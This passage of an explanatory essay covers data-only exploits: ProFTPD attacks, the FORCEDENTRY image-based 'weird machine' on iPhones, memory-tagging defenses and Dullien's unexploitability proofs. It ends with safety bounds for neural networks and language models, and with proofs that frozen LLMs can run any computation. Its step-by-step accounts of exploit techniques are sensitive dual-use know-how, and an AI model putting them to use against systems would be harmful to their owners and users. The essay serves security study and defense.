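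All three complete attacks were on ProFTPD, with non-executable data and address randomization switched on. In the first, the researchers stole the server's private encryption key. Randomization had moved the key to an unpredictable address, but the server could still find it by following a chain of stored addresses that begins at a known place. The researchers' program followed the same chain inside the server's memory, in 24 rounds, and then made the server send out the key as if it were ordinary output.

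The second attack turned the ProFTPD server into a bot that carried out commands sent over the network. It used the dynamic loader, a standard component that connects programs to their libraries and can perform arbitrary computation if someone controls the data it reads. ProFTPD's input filter rejected some of the necessary characters, so the attack copied those from elsewhere in the server's memory. Assembling the data took more than 700 exchanges with the server.

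The third attack defeated the read-only protection. The loader briefly switches off write protection when it has to correct addresses inside a program's code. The researchers gave it false data that made it write where they chose. They changed the server's read-only code and used it to open a command interpreter. Control-flow integrity relies on read-only code, so they could also bypass some versions of it and hijack the server's control flow. Abadi and colleagues had listed the loading of libraries as an exception to their assumption that code is not writable, but this exception did not apply to the voting machine's chips.

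### How much an attacker needs

All these attacks start from a memory error, and what the attacker can do next depends on the program. The bug chosen in bitcoind reached no gadgets. Hu and colleagues automated the search for gadgets and loops but combined them partly by hand, and they did not test whether all 1,273 reachable gadgets could work together. Cheng, Ahmed and colleagues write in a later survey, *Exploitation Techniques for Data-Oriented Attacks with Existing and Potential Defense Approaches*, that building such attacks "still requires a lot of manual work". They also repeated the ProFTPD attack and found that it left traces in the program's control flow. Every jump was legal, but some combinations of branches were incompatible, and some transfers occurred unusually often. Their results are preliminary, but a monitor might be able to detect long computations of this kind.

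Most attackers do not need a long computation. *Data-Only Attacks Are Easier than You Think* (Johannesmeyer, Bos and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that does not aim for universality and examines only a program's requests to the operating system, such as opening a file, sending data or starting another program. It tracks which stored values reach those requests unchanged. This requires no special knowledge of the program, which removes one of the two main obstacles Chen and colleagues faced.

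Across three web servers and two database servers, the tool found more than 5,800 security-sensitive requests that an attacker could influence by changing data. It generated 944 attacks on nginx and confirmed that they worked. Most let an attacker control what the server writes to a file or sends over the network, or where it does so, and one let the attacker run any program. The tests exercised between 27% and 49% of each server's code, so there may be more. The tool simulated an attacker with a suitable bug by changing values in memory itself, so the 944 attacks show how much damage such a bug could do in nginx, not that nginx has one.

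Universality seems less important in these results than the 2016 paper might suggest. An attacker could take over WU-FTPD by changing just one stored number, although universality did help Hu and colleagues find a hidden key and get past an input filter.

### Protecting the data itself

Control-flow integrity leaves the data exposed, so other defenses are designed to keep bugs from changing it. The most thorough is memory safety, which ensures that each operation in a program reads and writes only the memory it is meant to use. It would stop the overflow in the toy server before any gadget could run. Johannesmeyer and colleagues report that about 70% of the security bugs at Microsoft, Google and Mozilla are failures of memory safety.

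Memory safety has no effect on data that a program receives through its intended inputs, such as a script given to an interpreter or a document given to a language model.

Programmers can get memory safety by using a language that enforces it. Apple uses its memory-safe language, Swift, for new code and to rewrite selected components. Rewriting everything would be a huge job because so much existing software is in C and C++, which do not check memory accesses. Even programs in safe languages often depend on libraries written in unsafe ones, as *Securing software by enforcing data-flow integrity* pointed out in 2006.

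Another option is to add checks to existing C programs. Hu and colleagues cite a combination of tools that provides complete memory safety this way but adds 116% to the running time on average. The 2006 paper proposed data-flow integrity, which applies the idea of a map to data. A tool works out in advance which instructions may legitimately write each value, and before reading a value, the program checks that one of them wrote it last. In WU-FTPD, the check would find that the stored user number was last written by an instruction not allowed to write it. Hu and colleagues report that data-flow integrity adds 44% to the running time in a simpler version and 103% in a more precise one. Checking only the most sensitive values adds less, but leaves the rest exposed.

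Johannesmeyer and colleagues argue that it is hard to avoid choosing between complete and practical defenses against data-only attacks. Attacks on control flow have to corrupt a code address, so a defense can concentrate on protecting code addresses. Data-only attacks can use any data, so a defense that covers everything is slow or requires major changes to software or hardware, while a practical one leaves gaps. Chong (2025), in *Non-control-Data Attacks and Defenses*, likewise judged that researchers had not adequately addressed the threat, despite having long known about it.

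Special hardware can reduce the slowdown. One design, CHERI, replaces memory addresses with "capabilities", which also specify how much memory the program may reach through them. The processor enforces those limits, and software cannot forge a capability. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026), which tests the design by emulating hardware faults, lists data-only attacks among the threats that control-flow defenses do not stop. CHERI requires new processors and recompiled programs, so it cannot protect machines already in use.

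Memory tagging is now available to ordinary customers. When a program requests a block of memory, the system gives the block a secret tag, and later accesses must use the same tag. Neighboring blocks have different tags, so an overflow from one into the next causes a mismatch and the processor stops it. The system also changes the tag when it reuses a block, which catches programs that still use an old address. Arm published a specification for this in 2019, mainly as a way to find bugs.

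Apple judged that version too weak against attackers. For example, the version did not check access to untagged memory, which holds some of a program's global variables. Apple worked with Arm on a stronger version and made it the basis of Memory Integrity Enforcement, which it introduced with the iPhone 17 in 2025. The protection is always on and covers the kernel (the core of the operating system) and more than 70 processes. Apple describes the effect on performance as minimal, but it had to give up chip area, processor speed and memory, and the work took five years.

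Apple's own security researchers tried to rebuild earlier real-world iPhone attacks to work against the new protection, but failed with all of them. The protection still misses some bugs. If a buffer and a sensitive value are in the same block, they have the same tag, so an overflow from the buffer into the value causes no mismatch. Apple calls such bugs extremely rare.

In May 2026 the security company Calif announced a data-only attack on a Mac with Apple's M5 chip and the protection switched on in the kernel. The attack used two bugs and only normal requests to the operating system to gain full control of the machine from an ordinary user account. Calif's researchers found the bugs on April 25 and had a working attack by May 1. Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic, helped them find the bugs and develop the attack, though Calif says getting past the new protection also took human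 expertise.

An attacker would already need to be able to run programs on the Mac, so this was a less exposed target than a server that accepts messages from strangers. Calif said the protection "was never meant to be hacker-proof" and is intended to make attacks harder. Apple has since fixed the flaws in macOS 26.6, according to Calif's *Apple MIE exploitation challenge*.

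## An image file that ran a computer inside a phone

The iPhone enforces read-only code more strictly than most computers. All executable code on it must be signed using a certificate issued by Apple, according to Apple's *App code signing process in iOS, iPadOS, tvOS, visionOS, and watchOS*, and this rule also helps prevent apps from modifying themselves. Apple's *Operating system integrity* describes a hardware protection as well. Once the phone has started, its memory controller blocks writes to the kernel's code. Another layer is meant to keep an app's code from changing after the signature check, even if an attacker has taken over the kernel.

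Signatures cover a phone's programs, but not the pictures and messages from other people that those programs have to read. In 2021 a spyware company used this gap to break into iPhones with an image file that did its own calculations.

### Thirty-one files that were not GIFs

NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells governments phone spyware called Pegasus. In March 2021 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found Pegasus on a Saudi activist's iPhone. The group later re-examined a backup of the phone. *FORCEDENTRY* (Marczak, Scott-Railton and colleagues, 2021) reports that just before the infection, the phone had received 31 files whose names ended in ".gif", the extension for short looping animations, but none was a GIF. Twenty-seven were copies of one tiny Photoshop file that crashed part of the messaging software, and the other four were PDF documents containing a compressed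 image.

The researchers named the attack FORCEDENTRY and believed that NSO had used it since at least February 2021. They attributed it to NSO with high confidence because the spyware deleted its traces incompletely, in a way they had seen only with Pegasus, and because it used a process name they had never published but knew from a 2020 Pegasus attack on an Al Jazeera journalist. The Saudi activist was one of several targets. Security Affairs' *New zero-click exploit used to target Bahraini activists’ iPhones with NSO spyware* quotes Citizen Lab's finding that Pegasus had infected the iPhones of nine Bahraini activists, some of them through FORCEDENTRY or an earlier attack of the same type.

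The attack worked without the phones' owners tapping anything. In 2016, targets of such spyware had received text messages with a link, which a cautious person could ignore. With FORCEDENTRY, an attacker needed only the target's phone number or Apple username, as Beer and Groß (2021) explain in their analysis for Project Zero, Google's security research team. They considered it one of the most technically sophisticated attacks they had ever seen.

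The PDFs had false .gif endings, which got them to a program that should never have opened them. Apple wanted GIFs in messages to loop forever, so the phone processed every incoming file with a .gif ending before it displayed the message. The software that did this ignored the ending and guessed the format from the contents, so any sender could get a file to the code for more than 20 image formats, probably hundreds of thousands of lines in all.

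Apple had already tried to contain this type of attack. iOS 14 moved message parsing into BlastDoor, a new sandboxed service with little access to the rest of the phone (Groß, 2021). But the GIF step ran outside BlastDoor, in a process with looser restrictions. Marczak and colleagues suspect that NSO developed FORCEDENTRY in response to BlastDoor.

### Pictures as lists of commands

Some file formats are designed to hold programs. A PDF, for example, can include JavaScript code, although Apple's PDF reader does not seem to run it. The attackers instead used JBIG2, an image format from the late 1990s that has no scripting.

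JBIG2 compresses black-and-white scans of text. For example, it stores one picture of the letter "e" and a list of where to copy it on the page. The copies don't match the original letters exactly, so the file can also store corrections. A correction is a small bitmap that the decoder combines with the pixels already on the page, using the logical operation AND, OR, XOR or XNOR. With XOR, each black pixel in the correction flips the pixel beneath it.

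A JBIG2 file is therefore a list of drawing commands, and the decoder is a very limited interpreter that carries them out in order. The essay *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* observes that configuration formats and small special-purpose languages are almost always Turing-complete by accident. In a correct JBIG2 decoder, though, logical operations can only change pixels, so any calculation would only produce a picture.

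Apple's decoder had a bug that let a total grow too large for the space that held it and wrap around to a small number, so the decoder set aside too little memory. The attackers used the resulting overflow to remove the limits on where drawing commands could draw. The file could then apply the four logical operations to other data in the program's memory as well as to the picture.

### From pixels to an adder

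To see how drawing commands can do arithmetic, let a black pixel stand for 1 and a white pixel for 0, and shrink each command until it works on a single pixel. Two of the four operations are enough to add two binary digits:

| First digit | Second digit | XOR: digit to write | AND: digit to carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In a longer number, each column also has to add the carry from the column to its right. A standard design uses five operations per column (two XORs, two ANDs and an OR), or about 320 to add two 64-digit numbers. Comparing numbers is simpler. XNOR gives 1 wherever two digits match, so combining all the results with AND gives 1 only if the numbers are equal.

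This method can do more than addition and comparison. XOR with 1 flips a bit between 0 and 1. An AND followed by that flip is a NAND gate, and engineers can build any digital circuit from NAND gates alone. Beer and Groß report that the attackers' file had over 70,000 commands defining such operations. Together they made up a small computer with a full 64-bit adder, a comparator, and registers to hold the numbers in use. An unintended computer like this is called a "weird machine".

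The attackers needed a computer because the phone puts programs and data at unpredictable addresses. On a web page, they could have used JavaScript to find those addresses. The decoder processes an image file only once and, unlike ProFTPD, sends no replies, so this file had to search the phone's memory and calculate the addresses itself.

Beer and Groß call the result slower than JavaScript but "fundamentally computationally equivalent". This is true in that some list of commands exists for any finite calculation. But the decoder goes through the list only once, so longer calculations should need longer files. If the file had to spell out every addition in full, 70,000 operations would be enough for only about 200 additions. The computer was tiny, but the attackers didn't need it to do much.

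### A script for the phone's own software

In the second part of their analysis, Beer and Groß (2022) found that the image computer's only purpose was to make the phone evaluate a script stored in the image data. The script used an expression language that Apple provides for filtering lists, such as picking out the names that begin with a certain letter. The language once had only five simple functions, including sum and average. In 2007 Apple extended it so that an expression could call other parts of the phone's software, and people could then, with some ingenuity, write almost any program in it.

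The attackers' script deleted the file that had delivered it. It then got a process outside the sandbox to evaluate a second script, which sent the phone's model and software version to a server, then downloaded the next stage of the attack and ran it. Beer and Groß found no attempt in this part of the attack to inject instructions or to chain snippets of existing code. It did not corrupt memory, so memory tagging would have had no effect. They found it hard to distinguish the features it used from the vulnerabilities.

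The two halves of the attack relied on different weaknesses. The image computer depended on a memory error, as did the attack on the voting machine. The scripts ran on an interpreter that Apple had built to be powerful, and the mistake was letting a stranger's data reach it.

The public analysis stops at the download. Marczak and colleagues found that the spyware ran under several process names, which suggests that the attackers eventually ran a program of their own. Beer and Groß could not reconstruct how that program got past the signature check. Their evidence does show that an attacker using only software already on the phone could break in, leave the sandbox, contact a server and carry out the instructions it sent back. This attack is stronger evidence about practice than the laboratory attacks on the voting machine and ProFTPD, because a company sold it to customers, who used it on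 people whose phones had the latest updates.

### Fewer formats and a weaker language

Citizen Lab sent the files to Apple on September 7, 2021, and Apple released a fix for the image decoder on iPhones, Macs and Apple Watches six days later. *About the security content of iOS 14.8 and iPadOS 14.8* (2021) describes the fix as "improved input validation" and mentions a report that attackers may already have used the flaw. On September 23, Apple released the fix for phones as old as the iPhone 5s (*About the security content of iOS 12.5.5*, 2021). In May 2022, Apple updated the iOS 14.8 notice to add a flaw that let a process get around its sandbox, and credited Citizen Lab and Project Zero with finding it.

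Apple also did more than fix these two flaws. The code was already read-only, so Apple changed which data could reach each program and what the program could do with it. Beer and Groß report that iOS 15.0 moved all GIF decoding into BlastDoor and that iOS 14.8.1 cut the number of image formats the old route accepted. In iOS 15.1, Apple weakened the expression language so that it could no longer create or destroy objects, the units of data and functions that make up Apple's software. BlastDoor now also handles messages from known and unknown senders in separate instances, according to Apple's *BlastDoor for Messages and IDS*.

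Since iOS 16, people who expect to be targets have also been able to turn on Lockdown Mode, which Apple describes as an "extreme protection" that gives up functions and speed for security. In Messages, it blocks most attachment types other than certain images, videos and audio, and turns off link previews.

In September 2023 Citizen Lab caught a new NSO attack on the phone of someone who worked for a civil society organization in Washington. It again needed no click and used an image with a false file ending. Citizen Lab's *BLASTPASS* (2023) said that Lockdown Mode was believed to block it. Beer (2025), in *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit*, recalls expecting to find another computer made of image operations, because the file's format, WebP, also lets a file transform pixels. But he found that the image data only triggered a memory error.

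The attackers could do without a computer built out of image data because they already knew where everything was in the target process's memory and could write the correct addresses into the file in advance. Beer's working theory is that they had learned the memory layout through a separate attack on the phone's home-automation software. The attack chained together existing functions of the phone's software, then ran a long script in the same expression language that Apple had weakened two years earlier. NSO had built the computer in 2021 because a single file had to compute the addresses itself. When NSO could get them by other means, it broke into the phone with simpler techniques.

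In nearly all the cases Beer saw, the 2023 attack ran inside the BlastDoor sandbox, which FORCEDENTRY had avoided, so the attackers had to break out of it. To hide how they did this, they encrypted the next stage inside the file and sent the key later in a separate message, which investigators never recovered.

Flaws in image-reading software keep appearing. In August 2025 Apple fixed one that a malicious image could exploit, and acknowledged that attackers might have used it against specific people, according to TidBITS's *Apple Updates Block Zero-Day Malicious Image Exploit* (2025). Kovacs (2026), in *Apple Patches Zero-Day Linked to 'Extremely Sophisticated Attack'*, reports another, which Meta's security team found in CoreGraphics, the same Apple library that had the JBIG2 bug. Pegasus is also still in use. It infected the iPhone of a member of Serbia's student movement in December 2025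 and January 2026, again through a message that needed no click, according to The Hacker News' *Pegasus Zero-Click Spyware Exploit Infects Serbian Student Movement Member's iPhone* (2026). Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) identifies the rector of the University of Belgrade as another victim in 2026.

Beer argues that sandboxes "can only take you so far". They force an attacker to find more flaws, but they don't necessarily reduce the amount of code that a stranger's message can reach. Beer and Groß had already recommended in 2022 that the code reachable from inside a sandbox be limited to what the phone needs to work correctly, and be small enough for people to review by hand.

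## A password server proved safe even when its memory is corrupted

Attackers made the voting machine, the file server and the iPhone perform unintended computations using code the attackers had not written. The unintended computer they were using is called a "weird machine". *What are Weird Machines?* dates the term to a 2009 talk, and Dullien (2011) credits it to Sergey Bratus, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College. *Exploit Programming*, by Bratus, Locasto and colleagues (2011), treats every working exploit as a proof by construction that a system can perform a computation its owners thought impossible.

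Such proofs work in one direction only, because an exploit may exist even if nobody has found one. Showing that fixed code limits what an attacker can achieve requires a proof that no exploit exists. *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (Dullien, 2017) contains such a proof for a very small program. *Weird Machines in Transport Layer Security* (2026) calls informal proof sketches standard practice in the field and points to Dullien's treatment as a more formal one.

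### The machine the programmer meant to build

To define a bug, you have to say what the program should have done instead, so Dullien begins with the intended machine. It lists the states a system can be in and gives the next state and output for each state and input. (The loop that added one to a binary number was a machine like this, with two states.) The intended machine has no bugs by definition. But the programmer has only a general-purpose computer, and has to write a program that makes it imitate the intended machine.

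The computer can be in far more states than the intended machine has. A sane state represents some state of the intended machine. A transitory state occurs partway through a step, for example when a server has stored a password but not yet the secret that goes with it. It always leads to a sane state, whatever anyone sends next. Every other state is a weird state, which corresponds to nothing in the design. A programming error such as a buffer overflow can put the computer into a weird state, as can a hardware fault that flips a bit in memory.

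The program usually can't detect this. It keeps applying steps designed for sane states, and these usually turn one weird state into another. Whoever sends the input chooses which steps run. Programmers think of the input as data, but an attacker can equally well think of it as a program and of everything else as the machine that runs it. As long as every reachable state is sane, the input can only do what the design allows. Once the computer is in a weird state, the attacker has a new machine to program. Nobody designed its instructions, so the attacker has to discover them by studying the code.

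In this theory, an exploit is a program for the weird machine that violates a security property. A security property is a statement about inputs and outputs that should hold for the intended machine, so it has to come from the design.

### Guessing a 32-bit password

Dullien's example is a server that keeps secrets. A user sends it a password and a secret, both nonzero 32-bit numbers. If the password is new and the server holds fewer than 5,000 pairs, it stores the pair. If the password matches a stored one, the server prints the stored secret and deletes the pair. In all other cases it prints 0.

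The security property is that nobody can get a secret without knowing or guessing its password. Dullien makes this exact by describing a game. The attacker picks any strategy, including a randomized one, and sends the server some messages. The defender then stores a password and a secret chosen at random, and the attacker sends more messages. If the attacker sends n messages in all, the chance that the server prints the defender's secret must satisfy

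P ≤ n / 2³²

Since 2³² is about 4.3 billion, an attacker who sends a million messages has at most a 1 in 4,300 chance of succeeding. The bound applies to every possible strategy, so nobody has to predict what an attacker will try.

Dullien then lets the attacker corrupt memory. Once during the game, the attacker may pause the server at any instant, flip any single bit of stored data, and let the server continue. The attacker cannot change the seven memory cells that stand for the processor's registers, or the program, because the imaginary computer keeps its code in separate memory, as the voting machine did. Few real attackers can choose both the moment and the bit, but a server that withstands this attacker also withstands weaker ones.

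### Two programs for the same server

One version of the server stores its pairs in a flat array of 5,000 places, each with two cells. It finds a password by searching the array from the beginning. The whole program is 45 lines long.

Suppose the attacker has stored the secret 77 under the password 12, and then flips the last bit of that password, changing it from 1100 (12 in binary) to 1101 (13). The attacker could have made the same change through normal requests, by sending 12, receiving 77 and storing it again under 13. Flipping a bit in the defender's password doesn't help the attacker either, because an attacker who doesn't know the original password doesn't know the altered one.

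Some flips do produce a weird state. If the server holds 77 under 12 and 90 under 13, one flip can leave it with two pairs under the password 12, which the intended machine never allows. An attacker who requests 12 twice then gets both 77 and 90, but could have got the same two numbers without any flip by requesting 12 and 13. Dullien (2016), in *Understanding the fundamentals of attacks*, also considers flips in an empty place, where at worst the server prints a 0 it should not have printed and then returns to a sane state.

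The proof extends this reasoning to every strategy. For any attacker who uses the flip, Dullien constructs another who does without it and still receives every output the first one gets, at a cost of at most 10,000 extra messages. The extra messages are needed because a pair's position in the row can matter. The imitator may have to fill as many as 4,999 empty places with dummy pairs and clear them again afterwards. With corruption allowed, the bound becomes

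P ≤ (n + 10,000) / 2³²

The flip therefore helps the attacker no more than 10,000 extra guesses would, which adds at most about a 1 in 430,000 chance of success. Dullien concludes that it cannot double the attacker's odds, which follows from this bound for attacks of at least 10,000 messages. The proof assumes that the server is safe when nobody corrupts its memory. It also relies on a list of everything one flip can do. Dullien leaves readers to check that list against the code, which is short enough to check at 45 lines.

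Searching thousands of places for every message is slow, so the other version uses linked lists. Each record has a third cell, the link, which holds the location of the next record. The server follows the links, so it looks only at records in use.

In this version, an attacker needs to flip only one bit of a link to steal the secret. The server then looks for a record in slightly the wrong place and mistakes one kind of number for another. When it deletes the misread record, its normal bookkeeping overwrites the defender's password with a number the attacker can predict. The attacker sends this number as the password, and the server prints the secret.

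Both versions implement the same design, and the attacker cannot change the code of either. But the linked lists contain stored numbers that determine where the server looks next, while a corrupted cell in the flat array can only be a wrong password or a wrong secret. Data-oriented programming also worked by corrupting stored addresses. In the slides, Dullien suspects that a single linked list in the same memory as the flipped bit may be enough for "anything can happen".

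The slides also distinguish provable correctness from unexploitability. A program is provably correct if no input can bring it into a weird state. It is unexploitable by a given attacker if every weird state that attacker can cause leads back to a sane state without harm. The linked-list server could be correct and still leak its secret after a hardware fault.

### Complexity and control flow

Dullien concludes that complexity helps the attacker. Every operation a program can perform on its data becomes a possible instruction for the weird machine, so a program with more operations tends to give the attacker a larger instruction set. The two servers show that how the programmer implements those operations matters just as much. Dullien thinks most programs are exploitable, given enough preparation time. Two toy programs cannot establish that, but experts have a poor record of judging bugs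 harmless. Many were sure that attackers could not use certain memory errors in Sendmail and the Apache web server, or random bit flips from faulty memory chips, until working exploits appeared for all three.

Control-flow integrity, the defense that restricts a program to its intended jumps, would not protect the linked-list server. The attacker gets the secret even though the server never makes an unintended jump, and on this imaginary computer it could not, since no jump takes its destination from data. According to Dullien, real attackers often go after control flow because it is convenient. Hijacking it lets them program the processor, which is documented, instead of an awkward, undocumented weird machine.

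The theory also gives a way to judge defenses. If a defense blocks a particular technique, attackers may have to find a workaround only once and can then reuse it against the same target. Dullien prefers defenses that detect corrupted states in general and stop the program, whatever the attacker planned to do next.

Dullien says in his slides that measuring an attack's power by Turing-completeness is "a misuse of the term", because a machine can perform any computation without violating a security property.

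The definition is incomplete. *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (2019) describes programs that behave in ways their designers did not intend without ever entering a weird state, and argues that this behavior should also count as an exploit. The scripts in the iPhone attack raise a similar problem, because they used a language that Apple had deliberately made powerful. Proving that a program faithfully imitates its intended machine does not make the program safe if that machine is itself dangerous.

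### Input as a language

The password server takes only two numbers at a time as input. Most programs accept far more complicated messages, and in *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* (2011), Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues argued that this complexity is a main reason programs are so hard to secure. Their approach, language-theoretic security, treats a program's valid inputs as a language with a grammar. The part of the program that reads input should be a recognizer for that language, accepting valid input and rejecting everything else.

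How hard this is depends on the grammar. A simple finite-state machine can check messages that all have the same fixed format. If parts can be nested inside other parts to any depth, like brackets in algebra, the recognizer needs extra memory to keep track of them. For the most powerful languages the problem is undecidable, which means no procedure gives the right answer for every input.

Many programmers have used recognizers too weak for the job. For example, websites often put what visitors type into database commands written in a language called SQL. Programmers tried to filter out hostile text with simple patterns, but these cannot describe a nested language like SQL, and attackers kept getting commands through. Sassaman and colleagues recommend working out the small part of SQL that a given website needs and generating a recognizer for that part alone.

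Sassaman and colleagues summarize their advice as "computational power is privilege". Security engineers already try to give each program access only to the files it needs, and designers should be equally sparing with the complexity of the input a program accepts. An old hoax shows what happens otherwise. In the days of text-only email, Bratus and colleagues recall, people forwarded warnings that merely reading a certain message would harm their computers. Experts laughed, because plain text couldn't do that. A few years later, mail programs began to accept messages with active content, and the experts were telling people not to open mail from strangers.

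Their other principle is that programs which exchange messages must interpret them the same way. The researchers found web browsers and security software that read different names in the same security certificate, which could let an attacker pose as a bank. For complicated languages, whether two programs always interpret messages the same way is also undecidable. *Weird Machine Compositors* (2026) applies a related idea to platforms that link AI models with other software. Two stages that each work correctly can still form a weird machine together if the later stage accepts the earlier one's output without checking it.

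A correct recognizer would not have protected the linked-list server, because the attacker sends only valid messages and relies on a flipped bit. Sassaman and colleagues acknowledge that correct input handling greatly reduces what an attacker can reach but does not make a system unexploitable.

### Specifications for neural networks

Dullien's proof needs a specification, a precise description of what the program should do. The password server's specification takes one paragraph. Language-theoretic security also needs a specification, which the slides *Stopping 0 Days with Formal Languages* require to be "formal and complete". For some neural networks, people can write at least part of a specification, which makes a comparable test possible.

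Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, built a tool that tries to prove that flipping bits in a network's stored weights cannot break a given property. They tested it on small networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network scores five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn, and comes with ten safety properties. The researchers took 55 combinations of network and property that held without corruption. They checked each combination with up to one, two and four flipped bits allowed in any single weight, for a total of 165 checks.

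The tool proved the property safe in 14 of them. In 133 it found a change that broke the property, and in the other 18 it ran out of time. On average, at least 98% of the networks' weights were safe to corrupt, but an attacker who can choose which weight to change needs only one unsafe weight to break the property.

Results were better for some networks that recognize handwritten digits. With one flipped bit allowed, the tool proved that a network with three layers of 50 neurons would keep its answer on all 20 test images. A smaller network with three layers of 10 neurons failed on all 20. So a network can have a guarantee like the flat array's, at least for a narrow property, but the proof has to cover the weights as well as the inference code.

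A language model is much harder to specify. In *A non-anthropomorphized view of LLMs* (2025), a post on the blog ADD / XOR / ROL, Dullien defines safety for such a model as being able to put an upper bound on the probability that it will generate undesirable text. The probability of any given text is easy to calculate, but Dullien writes that "we largely fail at describing 'undesirable' except by example", so there is no definite set of texts whose probabilities one could add up.

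Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, replace such a description with a judge that labels each output harmful or harmless. The judge can be a list of forbidden words, another neural network or a person, and any guarantee is only as good as the judge. The guarantee also covers only one fixed prompt, whereas Dullien's bound for the server covers every sequence of messages an attacker could send.

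Even a single prompt has far too many possible outputs to check them all. The researchers' new method searches for harmful outputs and adds up their probabilities. This gives a proven lower limit on the risk, but a safety guarantee would need a proven upper limit. Ordinary sampling gives an upper limit with a stated level of confidence, but the limit is loose unless the sample is large. In the researchers' tests, samples totaling about 1,000 tokens contained no harmful output, and the upper limits still ranged from about 4% to 28%.

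Putting a recognizer in front of the model, as language-theoretic security would suggest, also faces a theoretical obstacle. Reingold, Rothblum and their co-authors (2025) prove that for some language models, no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. They do not prove this for every model.

A fixed gate around a network is much easier to specify. For the collision-avoidance network, a few lines of code could pass on the network's output only if it is one of the five permitted pieces of advice. This follows the recommendation to keep messages between components simple. But the gate would not block a corrupted network's advice to turn left when the aircraft needs to go right, since both are valid messages.

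## A frozen language model made to run any computation

If a language model's program and weights are both read-only, only its stored notes and the text it reads can change. Between 2023 and 2026, three papers examined how much computation someone can make such a model do just by choosing its text. Dale Schuurmans, a computer scientist at Google and the University of Alberta, worked on all three. The researchers control all the text the model reads, and the model follows the instructions in it, with no bug or attacker involved.

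### A model with an outside memory

A language model reads a limited amount of text at a time, for example 4,096 tokens. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) points out that if such a model always gives the same answer to the same text, it is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. It has the same kind of limit as the two-state loop that added one to a number, though it has vastly more states.

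Schuurmans connected Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion weights, to an external memory. A short program fetched a prompt from the memory, filled in some stored values and sent it to the model. It then searched the reply for commands to store values in the memory and carried them out. One of these commands chose the prompt for the next round.

Schuurmans set out to imitate a universal Turing machine, a fixed machine that runs whatever program its tape describes. He chose a small one, with 15 states and two tape symbols, and wrote a prompt for each state. Fourteen prompts specified different results for a 0 and a 1 on the tape, and the other specified the same result for both, making 29 cases in total. The model produced the correct result in all 29. Every step of every computation on this machine is one of these cases, so the combined system can run any program until it runs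 out of memory.

Getting the model to do this was difficult. Some other models failed, and the prompts had to be terse. Schuurmans could not get reliable answers to "if, then, else" conditions and had to use "if, then" instead. The outside program also did a little of the computing, such as adding one to the tape position. Schuurmans had kept that program too simple to be universal by itself, but the next paper still counted its help as a weakness of the result.

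### Reading from the front and writing at the end

*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) uses neither the separate memory nor the program that interpreted the model's replies. It uses a Lag system, a simple kind of computer that Hao Wang described in 1963. A Lag system consists of a string of symbols and a fixed list of rules. At each step, the system finds the rule that matches the first few symbols, adds that rule's output to the end of the string, and deletes the first symbol. A language model generates text in much the same way, by reading the existing text and adding to the end.

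A small invented Lag system can add one to a binary number. The symbol # marks where the number begins, and a plus sign after a digit means that the system still has to add one to that digit. The rules depend on the first two symbols:

| First two symbols | What the system adds to the end |
|---|---|
| A digit with a plus, then anything | The opposite digit, without a plus |
| A digit without a plus, then 1+ | The same digit, with a plus |
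| #, then 1+ | #, then 1 |
| Any other pair | The first symbol, unchanged |

To add one to 1011, or eleven, the string starts as # 1 0 1 1+. The first five steps go once around it:

| Step | First two symbols | Added | String afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | # 1 | # | 1 0 1 1+ # |
| 2 | 1 0 | 1 | 0 1 1+ # 1 |
| 3 | 0 1 | 0 | 1 1+ # 1 0 |
| 4 | 1 1+ | 1+ | 1+ # 1 0 1+ |
| 5 | 1+ # | 0 | # 1 0 1+ 0 |

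The last digit is now correct, and the carry has moved one place to the left. Five more steps produce # 1 0+ 0 0, and another five produce # 1 1 0 0, which is twelve.

With 111, or seven, the carry reaches the #, and the number needs another digit. The third rule then adds two symbols while the system deletes one, so the string grows by one symbol and ends as # 1 0 0 0, or eight.

The table expands to 20 rules, one for each pair of symbols. To test whether a language model can run this system, someone could send it 20 prompts, each containing the rules and one pair. If all 20 answers are right, the model can add one to a binary number of any length, because every step of such an addition is one of the 20 cases.

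### Checking two thousand rules

Schuurmans and colleagues' proof works the same way with a larger table. They translated the 15-state universal machine into a Lag system with 2,027 rules and 262 symbols. The string holds the machine's tape, and one symbol in it also records the machine's current state and position. They put the table into a system prompt, the standing text that precedes every input, and gave it to Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model. They then tested the model on every pair of symbols that has a rule. After some experimenting, they found a system prompt that led the model to apply all 2,027 rules correctly.

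At each step, the model had to find a pair of symbols in a table and copy out the answer. The weights and the system prompt stay the same for every program, and the string contains both the program and its data.

Google has since retired Gemini 1.5 Pro, so outsiders can no longer repeat the check. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) therefore uses Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download, and also reduces the table to 1,857 rules and 249 symbols. An automated search revised the system prompt by trial and error, using the rules the model had got wrong, until the model applied every rule correctly.

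*Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves a related theorem: a single finite transformer can compute any computable function if given the right prompt. The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, while the tests on Gemini and Llama used weights that companies had already trained for ordinary purposes.

### What the proof needs besides the model

The string must be able to grow without limit for the system to be universal. Only 16 of the 2,027 rules add two symbols, but without them the string would keep its original length. Universal machines are usually assumed to have unlimited memory. Here, that means most of the memory is outside both the model's weights and the text it reads at any one time.

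The proof also generates text in an unusual way. A simple loop gives the model the two symbols at the front of the string, adds the model's answer to the far end, and moves forward by one symbol. An ordinary chatbot instead gives the model only the latest part of a conversation that has grown too long. Schuurmans and colleagues acknowledge that their method might seem peculiar, because training prepares a model to predict what comes directly after the text it is given. Anyone who can call a model from their own program could write the loop in a few lines.

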